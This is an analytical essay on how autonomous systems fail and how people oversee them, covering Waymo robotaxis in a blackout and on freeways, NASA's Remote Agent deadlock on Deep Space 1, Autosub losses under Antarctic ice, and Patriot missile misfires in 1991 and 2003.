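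Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the blackout. But a car would sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm its choice before it proceeded, a precaution Waymo had adopted when it had far fewer cars. So many requests arrived at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars stood waiting on streets that were already jammed. Waymo has not published how many cars waited or for how long, so it is hard to know how much of the congestion they caused.

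In ordinary traffic, cars need help at different times, so a small staff can serve many of them. In a blackout, a large part of the fleet sends the staff the same question at once. One person who knew about the power failure could have answered for every car, but the system sent each request separately.

Waymo's main change is to give the whole fleet information about power failures, so that the cars can cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively" and request human checks less often. This should prevent the same backlog, but because it removes some of those checks, it is an improvement only if the cars handle such junctions well on their own. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders.

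It is less clear who prompted the decision to stop the service. Waymo says that it paused rides as officials were urging residents to stay off the streets, and then had its cars park and return to their depots in waves. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said that he had called a Waymo chief executive on Saturday to ask for the cars' immediate removal, after reports that they were making traffic worse and obstructing emergency vehicles. The San Francisco Standard (2025) notes that Waymo may therefore have acted at his request. Lurie also wanted a direct line of communication with the company during such events. If a city has to work out whom to call before it can have the cars removed, that time adds to the delay in stopping them.

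The woman in the Cruise collision would have suffered less if the car had stayed still, but the cars that stood still in the blackout could have delayed an ambulance. A robotaxi needs more than one safe default, and it must choose between them using sensor data that may be wrong.

### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

At a US Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, six weeks after the blackout, Waymo faced questions about the remote workers who help its cars. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of them work in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Waymo wrote in its letter two weeks later that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any time. Its fleet of more than 3,000 cars drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 paid rides a week. About half of the remote staff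 were in Arizona and Michigan and half in two Philippine cities, but only staff in the United States handled the more complex tasks, such as responding to a collision.

That is about 43 cars for each person on duty, though the number of active cars per worker is smaller because not every car is on the road at once. If more than 70 cars, or just over 2% of the fleet, need a person at the same moment, some must wait. The real threshold is lower because workers can take only the kinds of request they are certified to handle. Waymo treated its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, although its letter contained both of the figures used in this estimate.

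All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo's figures still set an upper limit. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of work a week:

70 × 7 × 24 × 3,600 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 106 seconds per ride

Even if the staff were never idle, they would have less than two minutes per ride on average, for cleanliness checks and collisions as well as driving questions. This supports Waymo's claim that remote staff do not drive its cars. It also means a fault affecting many cars at once would quickly overwhelm the staff.

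Waymo points out that the testing company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's recommended practice. The blackout and the wrong answer in Austin both came within a few weeks of the end of that year. An audit of training and procedures can find that a company follows good practice without showing how the system performs when hundreds of cars need help at once.

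### Floods and freeways in 2026

The main interruptions to Waymo's service in 2026 were deliberate restrictions rather than stalls like the one in San Francisco. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) lists several, including Waymo's decision in May to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. According to the recall filing for that fault, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. CBS News also mentions traffic disruption involving Waymo's cars during San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July.

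The longest-running problem was on freeways. In April and May, Waymo's cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car had sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, and later resumed the rides.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides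 in its other markets the same day. The company said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

Three cars made the same mistake in the same place, which is the kind of shared fault that Scharre warned about in weapons. A second human driver might have noticed the first one's mistake, but the Waymo cars all had the same software, so they were liable to repeat it.

The DMV acted six days after the cars entered the construction zone. That was quick compared with the history of the school-bus fault, but the freeway problem was by then at least six months old. The restriction applies where the fault is dangerous, leaves city streets open, and remains in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

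### The crash record

These failures occurred in a fleet that crashes much less often than human drivers do. Over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate, which is a large difference despite the small numbers. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

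Waymo chose the method and supplied the mileage, so independent results matter. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% below human drivers' rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

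Waymo's figures imply about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than average human drivers have. At 4 million miles a week, suspending the whole fleet would lead to roughly 12 more injury crashes each week if average human drivers covered the same distance. That is a good reason to prefer narrow restrictions, such as keeping cars off freeways or away from schools at certain hours, as long as someone knows where the fault is dangerous. Such restrictions remove few of those miles, so the risk of extra crashes does not justify leaving a known fault uncorrected.

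Crash rates also miss most of the failures described here. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the count, nor does one that blocks a junction in a blackout. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, where the DMV considered its cars a hazard. A company could therefore have an excellent crash record and still take months to notice that its cars were breaking a particular rule.

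The record also covers only one company. The institute found 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to count, but could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise, unlike Waymo, had not published how far its cars drove without a person at the wheel. American regulators require robotaxi companies to report their crashes but not their mileage. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the current data collection system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

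## Vehicles out of contact: a NASA spacecraft and submarines under ice

Waymo's remote staff can usually answer a car within seconds, but engineers couldn't respond that quickly to Deep Space 1 when NASA handed control of the spacecraft to an autonomous agent in May 1999. Space Daily put it 103 million km away early that month, so a radio signal took 11.5 minutes to get there and back. If something went wrong, the engineers' reply would arrive at least that long after the fault. A submarine deep under an Antarctic ice shelf is even harder to help, because its operators may have no way to reach it even when they know exactly where it is.

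### A spacecraft that planned its own work

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technology, including an ion engine, which pushes very gently for long periods, and a program called Remote Agent. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe Remote Agent's trial as the first operational use of artificial intelligence in space flight. Controllers normally send a spacecraft detailed sequences of commands, but they could give Remote Agent goals instead. NASA's report on the trial, *Remote Agent Experiment Validation*, gives the example of photographing a list of asteroids over the next week while thrusting 90% of the time.

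Remote Agent had three parts. The planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks that the spacecraft had the resources to carry out. The executive ran the schedule by sending commands to the spacecraft's systems. A diagnosis program called Livingstone monitored the hardware, worked out what had failed and suggested repairs to the executive.

Engineers had prepared simulated faults for the trial, which began at about 11 a.m. California time on Monday 17 May. On the first day, the camera appeared to be stuck on, so Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera would use. Later that week, as JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* describes, the software fixed an electronics unit by reactivating it. It also correctly identified that a sensor was faulty, not the device it was measuring. If Remote Agent itself misbehaved, either the ground team or the spacecraft's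 own fault protection could disable the whole experiment with a single command.

### The engine that stayed on

At 7 a.m. on Tuesday, about 20 hours into the trial, the team noticed a problem. Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space* (1999) reports that the first indication was that Remote Agent had not commanded the ion engine to shut down as expected. The spacecraft, still under thrust, would have looked healthy to anyone who did not know the engine was due to stop. The team could spot the problem because Remote Agent worked from an explicit plan.

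The executive had frozen, although the rest of Remote Agent was still working. Livingstone could do little, since the executive had to carry out any repair Livingstone suggested. The team traced the fault by late afternoon, so identifying it took nine or ten hours. Havelund and colleagues report when the team noticed the freeze but not when it happened, so the delay before detection could have been anything from minutes to most of a day.

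The cause was a deadlock between two threads, which are sequences of instructions that a computer runs side by side by switching between them. Here, each thread slept until it received a signal from the other. Every signal had a counter that went up by one each time a thread sent it. Before going to sleep, a thread compared the counter with the last value it had seen, to avoid sleeping through a signal that had already arrived. Call the threads A and B:

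1. Thread A checks the counter for B's signal. The number has not changed, so A is due to go to sleep.
2. Before A is asleep, the computer switches to B, which sends its signal. The counter goes up, but the signal wakes nobody because A is still awake.
3. B goes to sleep until A signals back.
4. The computer switches back to A, which carries on from where it stopped. It has already passed the check, so it goes to sleep without looking at the counter again.
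5. A will signal B only after B wakes it, and B will signal A only after A wakes it. Both sleep for ever.

The fix is to put the check and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the computer cannot switch to the other thread. B's signal then arrives either before the check, which detects it, or after A has started waiting, in which case it wakes A.

In more than 300 hours of testing for the two-day trial, the deadlock had never appeared on JPL's ground version of the flight system. But 300 hours without a deadlock show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one per 100 hours. At one per 100 hours, the chance of at least one deadlock in the first 20 hours of flight would have been 18%. The tests were an even weaker guide to the flight than these figures suggest, because the order in which threads take turns is very sensitive to what else the computer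 is doing.

### A mistake that had come up before

Havelund and his colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center had found the same kind of mistake in Remote Agent two years earlier. In April and May 1997, they checked part of the executive with a model checker called SPIN. An ordinary test covers only the order in which a program's threads happen to take turns during that run, while a model checker works through every possible order in a simplified model of the program. If any order breaks a rule the engineers have stated, the checker lists the steps that led to the violation.

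They reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive's code to a 500-line model. Before starting work, a task in the executive locks the settings it depends on, such as a camera being switched on, so that no other task can change them. The first rule they stated was that a task must release all its locks before it ends, and the second was that if a locked setting unexpectedly changes, every task relying on it must stop. Building the model took 12 person-weeks, but each run of the checker took at most 20 seconds and covered up to 200,000 states.

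Havelund and colleagues found five errors using SPIN. One broke the rule about releasing locks, three broke the rule about stopping tasks, and one only made some code run twice. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found the errors. In one of the five, a thread that watched for changed settings checked for changes, found none and began waiting, so it missed a change that arrived between the check and the wait. Havelund and colleagues suggested enclosing both steps in a critical section.

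The code that froze in 1999 had this same flaw. The developers wrote it after the 1997 check ended, and nobody checked it in the same way. Havelund and colleagues explain that their project was meant to evaluate the method and had neither the mandate nor the resources to verify all of Remote Agent. Once the developers knew the pattern, they might have caught the flaw without modelling anything, by looking at every new place where a thread checked a counter and then waited.

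After the deadlock, the group at Ames spent a weekend trying to find the fault without being told where it was. One team read the code and flagged about 700 suspicious lines. A second team built a model from those lines, and by Sunday morning its model checker had found the deadlock that had occurred in flight. This is good evidence that the method can quickly confirm a suspected fault, but weaker evidence that it would have found this one without hints. The group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997.

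Model checking has limits even when engineers apply it to all the code. The 1997 group chose its simplifications informally and accepted that these might have removed some errors along with the detail. Someone must also state the rules in advance, and a rule that an agent should pursue its goal sensibly is harder to write down than "Release every lock before ending."

### Why the team could take its time

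The recognition delay of nine or ten hours, while the engineers looked for the fault, caused almost no harm. The spacecraft was healthy, and an ion engine pushes so weakly that a few extra hours of thrust change the course only slightly, so the rate of harm in the harm model was close to zero. At Knight's average rate, the same delay would have cost more than $5 billion.

The low rate also justified diagnosing before disconnecting, whereas Knight should have disconnected first. The team left the executive frozen, used low-level commands to collect as much information as possible, and only then stopped the experiment. An immediate shutdown might have destroyed the evidence.

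The engineers also wrote a correction to the software but did not send it, because they had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock very unlikely to recur. On Friday they ran a new six-hour scenario with the fault still in place, and it completed the remaining 30% of the trial's objectives. One deadlock in about 320 hours of testing and flight suggests a chance of roughly 2% in six hours, although conditions in flight may have made one more likely. The team could have ended the experiment again if the deadlock had recurred, whereas the correction could have failed in ways nobody had seen.

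### Autosub2 and the emergency ascent

On 16 February 2005, Britain's National Oceanography Centre lost a robot submarine, Autosub2, on its second mission under the Fimbul ice shelf, part of the floating edge of Antarctica's ice sheet. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, place it about 15 km from the open sea, beneath 250 m of ice. A beacon gave the team the vehicle's precise position, but they had no chance of recovering it, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*.

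The inquiry led by Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, concluded that a technical failure on the vehicle had caused the loss. It could not identify the failure because nobody could examine the vehicle. It judged a loss of power and a command to abort the mission to be equally likely explanations. It also estimated where the underlying fault had come from, giving 52% to manufacture and assembly, 25% to maintenance, 14% to design, 7% to operations and 1% to external causes.

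Those percentages look more precise than they are. According to Griffiths and Trembanis, the inquiry reached its estimates by having experts agree on a single group judgement, a method prone to groupthink. The estimates are a reasonable guide to what to improve, and Strutt recommended particular attention to electrical connectors and wiring, but they are not evidence that poor assembly sank this vehicle. The inquiry had better support for its criticism of the management, since it could establish without the wreck that the design team had no formal procedure for assessing technical risk.

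If an abort command was responsible, the submarine's safety mechanism caused the loss. When an Autosub vehicle aborts, it rises to the surface. Like the Cruise car's attempt to pull over, this is safe only if nothing is in the way. In open water, the vehicle can report its position by radio once it surfaces, and a ship can collect it. Under an ice shelf, it stops against the underside of the ice. Griffiths and Trembanis put the chance of recovery there at almost zero, unless the vehicle is within a few hundred metres of the edge or someone drills down to it at great expense.

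Other faults also become more dangerous under ice. In 1999, a software fault left an earlier vehicle, Autosub1, circling at its working depth in the North Sea seven hours after launch. The crew found it easily by listening for its acoustic beacon. Griffiths and Trembanis report that one expert put the chance of losing the vehicle to this fault at 0.001 in open water, 0.003 near the coast, 0.1 under sea ice and 0.7 under an ice shelf.

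### Putting a number on the risk of loss

Scientists wanted to send Autosub3, the successor to Autosub2, under the ice at Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. Nobody could calculate the risk from past losses, because only two such vehicles had ever tried to work under an ice shelf, and both were lost. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes how the oceanography centre estimated the risk from less serious faults instead.

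Brito and Griffiths began with records of faults on Autosub3's earlier missions, all in open water. Eight outside experts estimated the chance that each of 63 faults would have led to the loss of the vehicle in each of four environments. In one case, bad wiring joints had caused a network failure, and the vehicle had aborted its mission and surfaced safely. The more pessimistic experts put the chance of losing it after such a fault under an ice shelf at 0.84. Brito and Griffiths then combined the estimates with the missions' distances to calculate how the chance of survival fell as a vehicle travelled further.

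Averaged over all the faults, the experts' estimates of the chance of loss under an ice shelf ranged from 0.07 to 0.39, so Brito and Griffiths kept separate models for optimists and pessimists. *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) later set out the statistical method in full, but no method of averaging can show which group was right.

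Before the expedition, the centre's director set the highest chance of loss he would accept for each possible programme of missions, taking into account what the vehicle cost to buy, run and replace. The first estimates of the chance of loss were far above his limits.

| Programme at Pine Island Glacier | Accepted chance of loss | First estimate, optimists to pessimists | Monitored distance needed to meet the limit |
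|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter missions, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Shorter missions, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Shorter and longer missions, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Shorter and longer missions, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The main remedy was to monitor the first part of each mission before sending the vehicle under the ice. Many faults appear early, so a vehicle that has already run well for some distance is less likely to fail in the next stretch. The team also redesigned a faulty actuator, one of the motors that move the control surfaces, and removed the associated faults from the calculation. In its revised estimates, the team also assumed that ten short trial missions would pass without a fault, though it did not yet have those results.

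The expedition took place in January 2009. On its fourth trip under the ice, Autosub3 failed to avoid a collision and hit the ice 55 km from the edge. It was damaged but found its way back to the meeting point in open water. It had also discovered a ridge about 300 m high on the seabed, and the scientists asked for two more missions to study it. Three of the centre's own experts rated the collision as having had a 0.58 chance of causing the loss of the vehicle, and the team added this to the model. The updated chance of surviving a distance of x km was

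S(x) = exp(−(x ÷ 3055)^0.5716)

This gives a 91.1% chance of surviving 48 km and an 86.8% chance of surviving 100 km. For a vehicle that has already survived 48 km, the chance of loss by 100 km is therefore

1 − (0.868 ÷ 0.911) ≈ 4.7%

Brito and Griffiths report about 5% for each mission and 9% for the two together, based on 100 km under the ice and a monitored distance of 48 km. The calculation gives those figures only if the monitored 48 km are part of the 100 km. If the vehicle first travels 48 km under supervision and then 100 km under the ice, the total is 148 km, and the same formula gives about 8% for each mission and 15% for both. The longer total fits the missions better. On one, Autosub3 travelled 157 km, including about 55 km in each direction under the ice shelf, or about 110 km in all.

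The director approved both missions, and Autosub3 returned from each. That does not settle which figure was right, since a vehicle with a 15% chance of loss would still usually return. The higher figure might not have changed his decision, because he had earlier been willing to accept 20% for a larger programme. The calculation was useful because he could compare a stated risk with a stated limit, and others can now check the arithmetic.

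### What can replace intervention

Operators often can't intervene once a vehicle goes under the ice, so they have to take precautions beforehand. On-board fault handling can deal with some problems, as Remote Agent did with the simulated sensor failure, but the response has to suit the surroundings. Autosub3 survived its collision at Pine Island Glacier because it headed for open water, and it would probably have been lost if it had tried to surface. Fault handling also has to work when the main agent does not. Livingstone depended on the executive, but Deep Space 1's own fault protection could switch off Remote Agent entirely.

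A monitored trial run lets people intervene before the vehicle goes under the ice. According to the formula for Autosub3, a vehicle sent straight under the ice for 100 km has a 13% chance of being lost, compared with 8% after a successful 48 km trial. After the same trial, a 50 km journey under the ice carries a risk of about 4.6%. Two such journeys carry slightly more risk than one of 100 km, so splitting a long survey into short ones doesn't reduce the total risk by this formula. It does let the crew inspect the vehicle and recover its data between missions.

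Some risk remains however careful the operators are. In January 2024, the University of Gothenburg lost its submarine Ran under the Dotson ice shelf in West Antarctica. Ran had surveyed the same shelf successfully two years earlier, but this time it did not return to its meeting point, and nobody can establish why without the vehicle.

The owner of a research submarine can reasonably accept a stated chance of losing it, because the owner bears most of the loss and the scientists who might lose their data want the mission to go ahead. At a 20% risk per expedition, the owner should expect to lose a vehicle about once every five expeditions and can budget for a replacement. This reasoning does not apply to an agent that can injure people who never agreed to the risk.

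## The Patriot missile system, 1991 and 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, and a fault in it can kill people who never agreed to the risk. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. These batteries had crews at the controls, unlike the spacecraft and the submarine that engineers could not help because of distance and ice.

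### What the system does and what its crew decides

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers, and several batteries report to a battalion headquarters. The radar scans the sky, and the computer estimates what each object is from how it flies and displays it as a symbol. The crew is supposed to supply information the computer lacks, such as the rules of engagement and reports from other units.

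How much the crew decides depends on the system's operating mode. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system holds its fire until an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. In Scharre's terms, Patriot is a semi-autonomous weapon in semi-automatic mode and a supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode.

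John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. An engineer once told him that the contractor had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in a lower and much more crowded part of the sky, where the computer is more likely to mistake one object for another. Studies Hawley took part in before the Army introduced Patriot in 1984 suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software handled ambiguous cases badly. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

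In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot faced ballistic missiles for the first time. The missiles arrived too fast for an operator to approve each step, so crews switched the system to automatic mode.

### A clock that lost a second every 12 days

A Scud, a crude ballistic missile, hit the barracks at Dhahran. The main account of the Patriot's failure is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programmes for Congress. GAO staff checked the Army's explanation against the computer's instructions.

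When the radar picks up something that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and searches only that area, called the range gate. If the object turns up there, the computer treats it as a Scud and tracks it. The computer bases the prediction on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and had to convert the count to seconds. Binary notation builds fractions from halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and one tenth never comes out exactly, just as one third never ends in decimals:

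0.1 = 0.0001100110011001100110011… in binary

The Patriot computer did its arithmetic in registers of only 24 bits, so it cut this number short. GAO doesn't state the loss on each tick, but its table of errors fits a register that kept 23 binary places:

stored value = 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046

loss per tick ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

At that rate, the clock lost one second in about 12 days, which is better than most quartz watches manage. After 100 hours, it had counted 3.6 million ticks:

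3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A uniformly slow clock should do little harm here, because the computer needs the time between two detections, and an equal error in both times cancels when it subtracts one from the other. The gate drifted further the longer the system ran, so the computer must have been comparing times that it had converted in different ways. GAO does not explain this step.

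GAO puts the shift after 100 hours at 687 metres. That assumes a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second (687 metres ÷ 0.3433 seconds), or nearly 4,500 mph, but the same report gives the Scud's speed as about Mach 5, or 3,750 mph. At that speed, the shift would be 576 metres. The table shows both figures, and also the shift as a share of the gate, calculated from a measurement Israeli forces made after eight hours.

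| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift according to GAO | Shift at 3,750 mph | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 m | 6 m | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m | 46 m | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m | 115 m | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 m | 276 m | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 m | 414 m | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m | 576 m | 250% |

The discrepancy makes no difference to what happened at Dhahran. Army officials told GAO that the system would fail to track a target once the gate had shifted by 50%, which puts the target at the gate's edge. Alpha Battery, which was responsible for Dhahran air base, had been running for more than 100 hours, five times as long as it took to reach a 50% shift.

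The crew had nothing to approve or veto, because the system never tracked the Scud. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, no battery fired a Patriot as the missile came down, and the attack also wounded 97 people. A working battery might still have missed. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute between the Army and scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about how well Patriot performed in that war.

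### A warning without a number

The first sign of the fault reached the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. It came from Israel, where commanders had attached data recorders to the Patriots they controlled. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders chose not to use the portable ones available because they believed a recorder might cause the system to shut down unexpectedly. A shutdown during an attack would have been dangerous, but restarting a Patriot took only 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, which would have removed the error.

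The Project Office confirmed that accuracy fell over time and quickly wrote a correction, which it released on 16 February. But its officials assumed that other crews, unlike the Israelis, did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a stretch. Patriot's designers had meant it to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia, the Army had mostly put its batteries in permanent positions, to guard against missiles that could come at any time.

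On 21 February, the office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. It did not say how long was very long. According to GAO, officials saw no need for more detail because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. Yet they already had the data to work out the limit. The gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours, the shift grew in proportion to time, and tracking failed at 50%:

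8 hours × (50 ÷ 20) = 20 hours

Alpha Battery's last continuous run must have begun on about the day the warning went out. If the warning had included an instruction to restart every 12 hours, the shift would never have passed 30%, and each battery would have been out of action about 0.2% of the time. Six batteries guarded the airfields and ports around Dhahran, so their crews could probably have taken turns restarting them. The crews could have done this without understanding binary fractions or waiting for new software.

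The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Delivery had taken ten days because the Army had to arrange air and road transport in wartime. To install the software, the crew would have had to shut the battery down for an hour or two.

The three delays do not fit this case well, because the people who saw the sign were not the ones in danger. The Project Office found the arithmetic error within five days, which looks like a short recognition delay. But it understood the fault only as a loss of accuracy, when the crews needed to know that their batteries would stop working after 20 hours. Unlike OpenAI, which was late in telling Services Australia about a known hazard, the Project Office sent its message on time, but readers could not tell from it whether it applied to them.

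### A minute to identify a Tornado

Twelve years later, the Patriot system had the opposite problem of detecting threats that did not exist. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile destroyed it as it began its descent, killing the pilot and the navigator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which had access to the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

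The crew's only automatic check was identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded signal to an aircraft and gets an automatic reply if the aircraft is friendly. The Tornado did not reply. The inquiry concluded that its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The equipment had worked in a check before engine start, but there was no firm evidence that it had answered any signal during the flight. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

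The crew could not easily check with anyone else because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that it fired by itself. If the crew had known more about the air traffic, they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken equipment.

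The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to match a descending Tornado, because the programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide and not on what Iraq was known to have. The inquiry also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

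*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failed IFF equipment and found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes. The British explanation is more useful because some aircraft were bound to have broken IFF equipment among 41,000 coalition flights, and a safe procedure has to allow for that.

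### "Bring your launchers to ready"

The British inquiry took 12 months to conclude, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, but the next shooting came 11 days after the one it investigated. On 2 April, two Patriots hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

Commanders had changed the procedure after the Tornado was shot down. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was meant to give people a second look at each target.

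Then radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, wanted to prepare to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. Hawley writes that the director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

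There was no ballistic missile. Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the expected target. According to Hawley, the seeker found the F/A-18 instead. He doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

The new precaution had turned the order to prepare into an order to fire. Like Knight's engineers when they removed the new code, the commanders responded to the last failure without working out how their change would interact with the rest of the system. A safer arrangement would have required a separate command to fire, or shown a warning on the screen that a ready launcher would shoot at once.

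An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley calls that hindsight bias. The board knew that the track was false, but the director's equipment had identified it as an incoming ballistic missile, and he had seconds to discover the error.

### Why the veto did little

Both shootings happened even though people had the formal power to prevent them. The accounts differ on how automatic the Tornado launch was. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley traces both shootings to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Whether the crew had to approve the launch or step in to stop it, they would have had the same information on their screen and the same minute to decide.

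The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed evidence from outside the computer to overrule it. The symbol showed only the computer's classification, so studying it more closely would not have helped. The computer already used the lack of an IFF reply to classify objects as hostile, so the missing reply was not independent confirmation. A reply could also fail to arrive because the aircraft's equipment was broken or the battery lacked the codes, and both were true that night.

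The crew also had good reason to doubt the symbol, if anyone had given them the figures. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days of war, against some 41,000 coalition flights. Suppose the software recognised every enemy missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones:

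4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31%

Nearly a third of the alarms from a system that correctly identified 99.99% of friendly flights would still have been false. In the war, at least two of 11 engagements (18%) were mistakes. There may have been other false alarms on which crews did not fire.

Two shootings in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, so a trial of 10,000 similar flights would probably have had none. But the Army did have warnings. The Defense Science Board notes that the encrypted IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will to fix it. Hawley adds that operational tests before 2003 had produced some of the same kinds of incident.

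### What Hawley found about the crews

After the shootings, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert for "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the study that followed.

He found the out-of-the-loop problem that Bainbridge had described in chemical plants, and the Army had made it worse. After the 1991 war, the Army was so pleased with Patriot that it put less experienced people in the crews and trained them less. Training concentrated on drills that crews could perform by rote, and the Army took success in the drills as proof that a crew was ready. Like the software, crews became "brittle", able to handle the cases they had been trained for and little else. Under its personnel rules, the Army then moved people to other jobs before they had become experts.

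US policy required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody had clearly defined it. According to Hawley, officials in practice treated the requirement as met if a person was at the control station. He argues that if the crew has too little training, Patriot is in effect fully automatic, whichever mode it is in. He is not sure that any amount of training would be enough, because people are poor at staying alert for a rare event and then judging it in a hurry.

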